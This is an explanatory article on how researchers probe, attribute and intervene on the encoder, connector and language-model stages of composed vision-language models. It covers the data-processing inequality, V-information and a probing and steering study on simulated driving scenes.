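# Probing and Attribution Across the Parts of Composed Vision and Language Models

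## Composed models, probes and attributions

A composed model feeds the output of one trained model or module into another. Most programs that answer questions about pictures have this form. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into the format a language model accepts, and the language model produces the answer.

Probing and attribution are two ways to study what happens inside a composed model. A probe is a small model trained to predict a known property, such as the colour of a car, from the vectors inside a larger model, which is left unchanged. An attribution divides the larger model's output score among its inputs or internal parts. Researchers apply both methods where the parts of the composed model connect, because a wrong answer about the car's colour does not alone show whether the encoder's output lacked the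 colour, the connector lost it or the language model did not use it.

The parts of a composed model are often trained separately before they are joined. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first LLaVA model, which combined an existing image encoder with an existing chat model. The first stage of training adjusted only a single matrix between the two, using 595,000 captioned images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a much larger language model. The researchers joined a vision encoder of 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, and trained only the connector, which has about 50 million.

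Composed models differ in how separate their parts remain, though. LLaVA's second training stage also updates the language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then training all the parts together on about a trillion more. This joint training changes the encoder, so a finding about the original encoder may not hold for the one in the finished system.

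### One image and one question

An example input to LLaVA-1.5-7B is a photograph of a yellow car with the question "What colour is the car?" *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this model as an improvement on the original LLaVA from earlier that year.

The picture enters the vision encoder as a square of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through 24 layers. It outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other. *ConvCue* (2026) points out that the vector for a patch of the car's door may therefore also carry context from elsewhere in the picture. Some of the information about the car may also sit in the vector for a patch of road.

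The connector is a small two-layer network that processes one vector at a time. It converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the length of the language model's word vectors. The resulting 576 vectors, still one per patch, are the visual tokens.

The question goes through fewer steps than the image before it reaches the language model. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table (the embedding) maps each token to a vector of 4,096 numbers. The system joins the visual tokens and the question tokens into one sequence and feeds it to the language model, which in this case has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The model outputs, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that it is the next token. If "yellow" has the highest probability, the system prints it, appends it to the sequence and runs again to produce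 the following token.

Write E for the encoder, C for the connector, emb for the lookup table and L for the language model, with x the image and q the question. The whole system is then a composition of functions:

p(next token | x, q) = L( [ C(E(x)) ; emb(q) ] )

The semicolon means "followed by". Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the same composition with a separate function for the joining step. In the formula, x appears only once, inside C(E(x)), so the picture can affect the answer only through those 576 vectors. If nothing in them depends on the car's colour, the language model can still print "yellow", but only by guessing from the question and the rest of the scene.

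Order matters too. In the language model each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Visual tokens usually precede the question, and Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, spell out the consequence: the states computed at the visual positions cannot depend on the question, at any layer. They are the same for "What colour is the car?" and "Is it raining?". Any processing that is specific to the colour question has to happen at the later positions. (The first LLaVA's training data placed the image before or after the opening question at random, and with the question in front the guarantee fails.)

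### Inside the language model

A layer is one round of computation, and all layers have the same form but different parameters. A hidden state is the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer. It represents what the model has computed so far about the piece of input at that token's position, and the layer number indicates how far the computation has progressed.

Each layer adds to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, give the rule, here in slightly different notation, for position i and layer l:

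h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention step, and f is the output of the feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. The running sum h is the residual stream. Its final state at a position is the starting vector plus everything the layers added, so we can identify what each layer contributed.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each position computes a query vector, and each position also offers a key and a value. The model compares the query at position i with the keys at i and before, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. For a single attention head (a layer runs several in parallel) the formula is

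output(i) = Σ_j softmax_j( query(i) · key(j) / √d ) · value(j), for j ≤ i

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights answer the question of where a position takes its information from, and in what proportion. They do not settle how much each source contributes, since that depends on the value as well as on its weight. In the car example the word "yellow" has to emerge at the last position, so some attention step must carry the colour there from the visual tokens, either directly or by way of the position of the word "car".

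An output layer turns the last position's final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Other ways to join the parts

The oldest of the common designs does not generate text. CLIP has an image encoder, which LLaVA also uses, and a text encoder. The two are trained together so that a picture and its matching caption receive similar vectors. To identify the colour of a car in a photograph, one would compare the photograph with "a yellow car", "a red car" and so on, and choose the caption with the highest similarity score. The two encoders' outputs are combined only in this score, which is a single number for each caption.

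Flamingo, an early large vision-language model, keeps the image out of the text sequence. It uses cross-attention, in which extra attention layers between the language model's ordinary layers take queries from the text positions and keys and values from the image vectors (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) report that most recent leading models have moved away from cross-attention and insert visual tokens into the text sequence, as LLaVA does. They also note that inserted visual tokens change from layer to layer along with the words, whereas the image vectors in a plain cross-attention model stay the same. Those image vectors therefore have no layer-by-layer changes inside the language model for a probe to track.

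Connectors differ mostly in how many vectors they let through. The cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence length, as Pathak and Han (2026), in *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models*, explain, and this gives developers a reason to shorten the visual part. Li and colleagues list the sizes for three open models:

| Model | Out of the encoder | Into the language model | Connector parameters |
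|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 vectors of 1,024 | 576 vectors of 4,096 | 21 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 vectors of 1,280 | 144 vectors of 3,584 | 45 million |
| Idefics2 | 576 vectors of 1,152 | 64 vectors of 4,096 | 743 million |

Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector, so each visual token still corresponds to a region of the image, though a larger one. Idefics2 uses a resampler, in which a fixed set of learned queries attends over the whole grid of patches. Its 64 outputs have no built-in location, so there is no well-defined set of tokens for the part of the image that shows a car, for example.

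Qwen3-VL feeds the image into its language model by four routes. One is the usual visual tokens. For the other three, the system takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder, passes each through its own connector and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The idea comes from an earlier model, DeepStack, whose extra inputs carried a higher-resolution view of the picture. The formula above needs changing for such models, because x reaches L by several routes, and a colour missing from one may arrive by another.

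Finally, one model may read text that another has written. Liu and colleagues used such a pipeline to make LLaVA's training data. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about photographs from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the photographs themselves. In their printed example, one of the five captions mentions "a black vehicle", while the others mention a vehicle, an SUV and a van with no colour. GPT-4 described a black SUV, and the other four captions alone would have given it no basis for the colour. In this kind of pipeline, anyone can read what passed between the models, whereas 576 vectors can't be read in this way.

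### Probes, attributions and interventions

A probe tests whether a particular reader can predict a property from a given set of vectors. For the car's colour, one would collect hidden states from many photographs where the colour is known, train the reader on some of them and test it on the rest. The usual choice is a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Lee and colleagues put one on the output of their connector, before any layer of the language model had run, and it distinguished object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96. Given one patch of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 96 times in 100. All 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03 to the AUC.

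The vocabulary readout, or logit lens, requires no training. It applies the language model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state and lists the highest-scoring words. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an unsupervised version of linear probing that uses the output layer in place of the probe's trained weights.

Attribution works backwards from a model's answer to find how much each input or part contributed to the answer's score. One widely used method, integrated gradients, moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up how sensitive the score is to each component at each step. Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5 with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", using 50 steps to divide the score for "Yes" among the visual tokens.

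An intervention changes a state inside the model to test whether the output depends on it. In the same study, Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at an object's location with an average visual token, computed from 50,000 other images to keep the substitute reasonably close to the model's normal input. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, turned 51% of the correct yes-or-no answers into wrong ones. Replacing the 40 tokens with the highest attributions had a smaller effect. So attribution and intervention can give different results about which tokens matter, at least for this model and this attribution method. The study kept only images in which the model stopped identifying the object once noise covered it, so the 51% applies to cases where the answer was already known to depend on the object's pixels.

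### Present, recoverable, used

"A probe finds the colour", "the model knows the colour" and "the model answered from the colour" are different claims, though it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. Most disagreements about composed models are about which of these claims a result supports.

Information about the colour is present in a set of vectors if the vectors depend on the colour at all. Information theory defines this dependence precisely. The information is recoverable if a specified kind of probe can extract it, and the model uses it if changing that information changes the model's answer.

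Whether information can be recovered from a representation depends on the method used to read it. In Lee and colleagues' system, a linear probe already separates object from background at the connector's output. But on a photograph of a dog on grass, the vocabulary readout favours "grass" in the early layers, even on the dog's patches, and does not start to favour "dog" until the middle layers. Someone with only the readout would wrongly conclude that the concept forms halfway through the language model. Veikherman and colleagues warn that a probe can also succeed through spurious cues. A colour probe, for example, might have learned only the shape of a taxi. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since it may have missed a signal that was there. Li and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they say they use "information loss" broadly to include whatever they cannot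 recover after the connector. They grant that a stricter reader might call some of it a discrepancy between representations rather than a true loss.

Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean one. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, gave the altered version to some of a model's several image entries and the original to the others, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later entries carried the blue object, and 5% when only the main entry did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the main entry changed between 65% and 74% of the answers and the later entries changed none, even though they contained the blue features. But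 in a further test on synthetic images, conflicting features at the later entries had a stronger effect on the relative scores of the two colours when Du and colleagues washed out the colours at the main entry. Whether a model uses a piece of information can thus depend on what other information it has.

The distinction matters for correcting errors. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. If the visual representation does not contain the color, the model needs a better encoder. If it does, a better encoder may not help, and the fix is to improve how the language model finds and uses that information.

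A probe reads the hidden states, integrated gradients use derivatives through the network, and an experiment like Du and colleagues' overwrites the vectors at one entry while leaving the rest alone. All three require the model's weights and a machine large enough to run the model. A user of a closed commercial system can recolour the car in the photograph and see whether the answer changes to match, but that tests the whole chain at once. Most published work therefore concerns open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues' 743-billion-parameter system is a rare exception, larger by their account than any language model in earlier studies of this kind.

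## Formal limits on information in chained models

If LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens do not depend on the colour of a car in the picture, the language model cannot recover that colour from them. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, extends this to every chain of models, though it constrains real chains less than one might expect.

### The data-processing inequality

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If a car is equally likely to have any of eight colours, the entropy of the colour Y is 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions settle it. The mutual information between Y and a set of vectors Z is the average amount by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty:

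I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Vectors unrelated to the colour give 0 bits, and vectors that determine it give 3.

Suppose a later stage W depends on the colour only through Z. The three then form a Markov chain, Y → Z → W, and the inequality is I(Y; Z) ≥ I(Y; W). Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves it in a few lines. When W is a function of Z, anyone who has Z can compute W, so having both reveals no more about Y than having Z alone. Taking Z away and leaving only W can keep the uncertainty about Y the same or raise it, but cannot lower it. For the encoder E and connector C of a composed model with image x, this gives

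I(Y; x) ≥ I(Y; E(x)) ≥ I(Y; C(E(x)))

whatever the size of the parts and however well their developers trained them.

Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, gives a minimum error rate when information is missing. If the visual tokens carry only 2 of the 3 bits about the colour, the error rate p of any reader of those tokens must satisfy H₂(p) + p·log₂7 ≥ 1, where H₂(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The smallest such p is about 0.14, so a language model of any size that receives only those tokens would name the wrong colour at least 14% of the time.

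The inequality applies to all the vectors at a stage together. Attention can add information about the car to the vector for a patch of road from one layer to the next, but the grid as a whole gains no information about the car.

### Side inputs and side paths

The question's text enters the system after the connector, so the stages do not form a simple chain for anything that depends on the question. Suppose the car is yellow in half of the photographs, and each photograph is equally likely to be paired with "Is the car yellow?" or "Is the car some other colour?". The correct answer is then "yes" half the time for any given photograph, and half the time for either question. The visual tokens alone therefore carry 0 bits about the answer, as does the question alone, but together they determine it. A probe for the correct answer would do no better than chance on the visual tokens but could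 be perfect at the last position. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* uses the same construction, with abstract bits, to show that conditioning can increase mutual information when the variables do not form a Markov chain. If the visual tokens and the question are treated as one stage, the inequality holds again, and the last position can hold no more information about the answer than they do jointly.

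Even a property of the image alone can leak in through the text. "What colour is the banana?" favours yellow before any picture arrives.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how the two sources combine in two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models. They split the information about the answer into a part that the image positions and question positions share, a part unique to each, and a part available only from both together. The yellow-car example consists entirely of this joint part. In the models' last layer, the joint part made up less than 2% of the total, while information unique to the question positions made up about 82%. By that layer, the question positions have attended to the visual tokens many times, so the 82% does not mean that the models ignored the picture. Wu and colleagues interpret it as visual evidence that has moved into the language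 positions. They call their numbers a proxy because the method averages and compresses the vectors and fits a Gaussian model before estimating the information.

According to *Seeing Before Answering* (2026), most vision-language models feed the language model from one late encoder layer, but some newer methods fuse several. With fusion, colour information missing from the deepest layer can still reach the language model from a shallower one, as it can through Qwen3-VL's extra routes. Treating everything that passes into the language model as a single stage accounts for these side paths. Among single-layer designs, models in the LLaVA family commonly use the encoder's second-to-last layer, so a probe on the final layer reads vectors that never reach the language model.

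### Why the inequality rarely locates a loss

The inequality allows each step to lose information but does not require it. A one-to-one step, which always gives different outputs for different inputs, preserves all the information, and there is reason to think many steps in these models are one-to-one.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against ordinary probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, never gives two different sentences the same vectors. One could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Under this assumption, no probe is needed to find out how much grammatical information BERT encodes.

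*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later supported this assumption by proving that language models of the kind used in LLaVA almost surely map different text prompts to different states at the last position. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Random initialization followed by gradient descent has probability zero of producing parameters in that measure-zero set. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models.

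The theorem covers sequences of discrete tokens, not the continuous vectors that a connector produces. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformer layers are one-to-one only on restricted sets of inputs. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can merge states that differ slightly. LLaVA-1.5, a composed model, also has at least one plainly lossy step, because it shrinks large photographs to 336 by 336 pixels. After that step, though, we cannot assume that information is lost merely because a network has processed it.

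Pimentel and colleagues also worked out what a probe's score has to do with mutual information. Let the log-loss be the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Then

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − log-loss

and the gap between the two sides is the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe closes the gap without changing what is in Z. They concluded that anyone who wants to know the mutual information should use the strongest probe available, against the usual preference for simple ones.

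Their own experiment shows how inaccurate an estimate can be. A BERT vector determines which word it stands for, so it cannot contain less information about the word's part of speech than a fixed vector looked up from the word alone. Yet in Turkish, deep probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty when given BERT vectors and 0.23 bits when given the fixed vectors. BERT vectors left less uncertainty than fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. Since BERT vectors cannot contain less information, their worse results must come from the probes and their limited training data. The same limitations could explain a drop in a probe's score across a connector.

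### Usable information

Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. For any realistic reader, however, the topic is far easier to predict after decryption.

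Their alternative, V-information, fixes a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. A reader f takes an input z and returns a probability for each label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log-loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y | Z) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[z](y) ]

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

The symbol ∅ means that the reader receives no input and can only predict from the labels' frequencies. The family must also contain readers that ignore their input, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, processing can increase V-information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing only makes existing information about Y more usable.

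Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that an ordinary probing experiment estimates V-information if the researcher scores it by log-loss. They answer Pimentel and colleagues' objection by giving up the goal of measuring mutual information. A scheme that gave every sentence its own serial number would have the same mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT, but it would be less useful.

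V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, whose common estimators perform poorly on long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple families of readers, the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. However, every result depends on which family is chosen. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the data instead, measuring what a reader can learn from a finite number of examples. Like V-information, this measure violates the data-processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the same idea of a limited observer to whole datasets to explain how computation alone can produce something worth learning.

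### Two bits and a linear probe

Accuracy can rise with no new information, as a small example shows. A state stores two random bits, a and b, whose four combinations are equally likely. The target is whether a and b differ.

No linear threshold can correctly determine whether two bits a and b differ in all four cases. A linear threshold outputs "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. Correct output for the two cases where the bits differ requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Correct output for the two cases where they are equal requires c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, contradicting the first sum. The rule "a + b is greater than ½" is correct in three of the four cases, failing only when both bits are 1.

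Suppose the next layer keeps a and b and adds one standard rectified linear unit (ReLU), r = max(0, a + b − 1).

| a | b | Do they differ? | r | a + b − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

The sum a + b − 2r is linear in the new state and gives the answer exactly, so linear accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. The mutual information with the target stays at 1 bit because r is a function of a and b.

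The contrast is greater with V-information. Before r exists, the linear probe with the lowest log-loss puts zero weight on both bits and always predicts 50%, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. With r, it is 1 bit. Linear probes on the original state therefore score 75% by one measure and 0 bits by the other, which is a reason not to compare studies that use different measures.

Linear accuracy can also fall without any loss of information. In the same example, if a later layer drops r but keeps a and b, linear accuracy returns to 75%, although any component that can compute r from a and b can still recover it. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in ELMo, an older language model. Usable information about part of speech, measured relative to the input word vectors, fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer above the input to 0.16 in the second. When they also gave the probe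 the input word vectors, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. So about half of the apparent decay was in information that the word itself supplies.

Whether a linear probe can perform better after the connector than before it depends on the kind of connector. The first LLaVA used a single matrix M, so a linear probe w applied to Mz computes the same thing as the linear probe wM applied to z. No linear probe after that connector can beat the best one before it, and any measured improvement would have to come from how the researchers trained or scored the probes. LLaVA-1.5's two-layer connector can compute units like r, so a linear probe could perform better after it.

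Many studies average the vectors of all patches before probing. This averaging is part of the probe, and Hewitt and colleagues include it in the probe's formula. Suppose one patch stores a random bit a and another stores an independent random bit b. A probe on the first patch can read a perfectly, but the best possible probe on the average, (a + b)/2, gets a right only 75% of the time, because the average is the same for a = 0, b = 1 as for a = 1, b = 0. The probe has discarded the difference between these cases, but the language model still receives both patches. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) instead reports linear probes by position, for patches and for words. This avoids the averaging but misses information spread over several positions. For example, neither patch alone contains any information about whether a and b differ.

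### Ease for the next component

Defenders of simple probes can accept all of this. They may argue that a probe should test whether the next component can easily extract the information, and that a linear probe measures this ease. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues conceded that this was a reasonable aim but objected that nobody had rigorously defined "ease".

However, the next component is seldom linear. A linear probe suits a language model's final hidden state because the output layer has the same form. LLaVA-1.5's connector is nonlinear and could compute r from the encoder's output, so a linear probe on that output would understate what the connector can use. An attention head is only partly linear. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers at each position, as a linear probe does, but it determines how much to take from each position by multiplying queries with keys.

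In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component being studied. They trained an attention head as a probe to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, while a more constrained version that used one matrix for both queries and keys extracted at most 23, a difference of 5 bits due only to the form of the probe.

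This tests ease of extraction better than a linear probe does, but it measures what a head could extract after being trained to do so. With BERT's own attention weights in place of the trained probe's, no head produced anything that strongly resembled a syntax tree. As the paper acknowledges, different heads may each capture part of a tree, and whether BERT uses the trees at all remained an open question.

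## How a stage-by-stage probing study works

In computer vision, the linear probe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They took networks that classify images and fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer. From a layer's features h, the classifier predicts the picture's class:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Training a probe adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

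In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can add information about the class, but layers can make the existing information easier for a probe to use, and the error fell at nearly every step. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the numbers in an image file. The printout contained more information, but a person could quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph.

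They also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The network learned its task, and only the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

A researcher can choose any property, including one the network was not trained to predict, and test at which layers a linear probe recovers it. In a composed model, those layers can run from the encoder through the connector to the end of the language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) does this for six models with under 4 billion parameters, because the computers in cars cannot run larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models. Two more are versions of VST, a model trained for spatial reasoning, and one of these has an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The sixth, DriveFusionQA,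 is fine-tuned for driving.

### Building a contrast set

Photographs with a pedestrian differ from photographs without one in many other ways, such as showing more pavements and shops, and a probe could use any of these differences. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided this by rendering scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could change one property and keep everything else the same. They made two contrast sets for each of four properties.

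| Property | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is there a pedestrian? | Is there a traffic barrel? |
| Count | Zero to four pedestrians | Zero to four barrels |
| Spatial relation | Which of a truck's blinkers is on? | Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? |
| Orientation | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Which way is the bicycle moving? |

Each object appears at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, except in the side-of-road set, which starts at 10. Each class has 500 images at each distance. In most sets, 400 of these come from eight simulated towns and are used to train the probe, 50 from a ninth town are used to choose its settings, and 50 from a tenth are used to test it. Memorising buildings or junctions from the training towns would therefore not help the probe in the test town. The side-of-road set uses only three towns, because the roads in the others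 were too wide, so it is less demanding.

How to split the images depends on what the probe might memorise. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, keeps matched images in the same fold, so that no probe is trained on one version of a scene and tested on the other. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) probes for the coordinates of points in charts and tests on combinations of x and y that were missing from the training images.

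Even a perfect contrast set leaves some ambiguity about what the probe has learned. If the only alternative to a pedestrian is an empty road, a probe for "pedestrian" may have learned to detect anything on the road. The barrels in the count set always stand in a neat row, so a probe could use the width of the row instead of the number of barrels. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that this arrangement explains why barrels were easier to count than pedestrians.

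### Reducing a layer to one vector

Next, they recorded the output of every encoder layer, the connector and every language-model layer. Each recording contains one vector per patch or token. Storing all of these vectors for thousands of images, dozens of layers and six models would have taken too much space, so they reduced each recording to a single short vector. How they did this determines what the probe's score means.

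The simplest reduction is average pooling, which takes the mean of all n patch vectors. A linear probe on the mean is the same as a linear probe on every patch followed by an average of the scores:

w · v̄ + b = (1/n) Σᵢ (w · vᵢ + b)

Averaging the patch scores works for detecting a pedestrian if patches that show the pedestrian score higher than the rest. It is harder to tell which of the truck's blinkers is lit, because one is lit and one is dark in both versions of the scene. Unless the encoder's output for the lit patch indicates whether it is on the left or the right, the two versions give the same scores in a different order, and therefore the same average.

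For the spatial and orientation sets, they therefore added a second reduction, which averages the left and right parts of the image separately and joins the two means into one vector. A probe can then compare the two sides, and the lit blinker raises the score of one of them. If the probe succeeds with average pooling, the patch vectors themselves contain information about the side, which Theodoridis and colleagues call explicit encoding. If it succeeds only with left-right pooling, the side is recoverable from the lit patch's position in the grid, which they call implicit encoding. In that case, the researchers supplied the left-right distinction by splitting the image. Failure with left-right pooling is better evidence of a missing signal than failure with average pooling, though averaging can still erase details within each half.

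Averaging also dilutes small objects. At 30 metres, the pedestrian occupies a box of 49 by 92 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 image, or about 0.2% of the area. The patches in that box contribute about 0.2% of the mean, and the rest varies from scene to scene. This averaging, which the language model does not apply, may therefore cause part of any decline with distance.

Inside the language model, the probe's input is the mean of the visual tokens concatenated with the last token's hidden state. When the image precedes the question, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the question. A high score for the concatenated vector does not show which part it came from.

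### Training and scoring the probes

The numbers in a hidden state can vary much more in one layer than in another, which makes some probes harder to train. Theodoridis and colleagues standardised each pooled vector f with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training images, and gave the result to the probe:

f̃ = (f − μ) / σ

z = W f̃ + b

Here z contains one score per class, or a single score when there are two classes. Standardising does not change whether a linear probe can separate the classes. The researchers tried a range of learning rates, kept the one that did best in the validation town, and averaged the test accuracy over ten repetitions.

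Guessing gets 50% right with two classes and 20% with five. To put the sets on one scale, they converted the observed accuracy a_o with the chance accuracy a_c:

a′ = (a_o − a_c) / (1 − a_c) if a_o > a_c, and 0 otherwise

A raw accuracy of 75% becomes 50% for the blinkers and about 69% for the counts.

The ten repetitions differed little, with an average standard deviation of 0.02. But they all used the same test images, and a two-class set at one distance has only 100 of them. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore computed the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for every score. It was 8 or 9 percentage points below the raw accuracy on average, and the main patterns still held. The interval does not account for differences between towns, because each set has only one test town.

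### What the probes found

In all six models, the probes for object presence scored at chance on the first encoder layers. By the middle-to-late encoder layers, their accuracy was close to perfect for objects at 5 to 20 metres and lower for objects at 30 to 50 metres. This gap narrowed across the language-model layers. For a pedestrian at 50 metres in Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy rose by 32% from the first of these layers to the last.

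Probe accuracy for count followed a similar course, but it was lower in the encoder and rose abruptly in the middle of the language model. For pedestrians at 10 metres in Ovis2.5, it rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16. In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, accuracy dipped at the connector and recovered later. The language model in both receives the image only through the connector, so information that became readable again in later layers cannot have been lost at the connector. Dips are harder to interpret in Qwen3-VL because it has four connectors and the published layer-by-layer results show only the one at the end of the encoder.

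The truck's blinkers gave the most striking result. With average pooling, chance-corrected accuracy stayed near zero throughout the encoder, then jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at short distances within one or two middle layers of the language model. In raw accuracy, the jump was from about 55% to 95%. It appeared in all six models, though it was slightly smaller in DriveFusionQA. With left-right pooling, accuracy at 5 metres already reached about 85% in the encoder of Ovis2.5 and 73% in that of Qwen3-VL. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the encoder preserves the layout of the scene, and that the language model derives which side is blinking from that layout and encodes it explicitly.

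In the other four models, left-right pooling recovered less from the encoder, yet scores rose just as sharply in the language model. The side of the lit blinker can only have come from the image, so the visual tokens must have contained it, and the low encoder scores must be due to the pooled linear probe. At 20 metres and beyond, the language model did not recover the side either. The encoder may have lost it, but the result would be the same if the language model had failed to find a faint signal.

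The probes recovered the pedestrian's side of the road more easily. The score reached about 76% in Ovis2.5's encoder with average pooling and was nearly perfect at short distances with left-right pooling. A pedestrian is much larger than a blinker and probably much more common in the training data.

Orientation had no such jump. A pedestrian's walking direction was poorly decodable with average pooling at every stage. With left-right pooling, it was partly decodable at 5 metres in the middle encoder layers, mainly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but decodability then declined. The bicycle's direction was easier to decode, but decodability also fell to nearly zero beyond 20 metres. Theodoridis and colleagues locate the main bottleneck for orientation at short range in the language model, which does not make direction easier to decode as it does for the blinkers. They also found a sharp drop at the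 connector in InternVL3.5. The models trained for spatial reasoning or driving showed broadly the same patterns as the others.

### Do the probes track the property?

Theodoridis and colleagues compared the weights of probes for different sets. If two probes have learned the same property, their weight vectors should point in similar directions. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs such as "pedestrian present" and "barrel present" were more alike than unrelated pairs, but the two orientation probes reached a similarity of at most 0.20. However, the probes were compared at the last token of the last layer, where the model is about to produce a word. Both presence questions are answered "yes" or "no", so their probes may have been alike because of the shared answer words.

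They then used the probes' weights to steer the models. While a model wrote a brief description of an image, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to its hidden states. With the direction for "no person", Ovis2.5 described the same road, barn and cornfields but left out the pedestrian. A trial counted as a success if at least one of the five steering strengths they tried changed the property and left the rest of the description accurate. Success rates were 94% to 100% for presence, 88% to 100% for the side of the road and 77% to 100% for the blinkers. For counts they ranged from 43% to 98%, excluding DriveFusionQA, where only 3 of 38 attempts with pedestrians worked. Steering did not work for orientation.

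Steering shows that these directions can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them without steering, and the study did not compare them with random directions of the same length.

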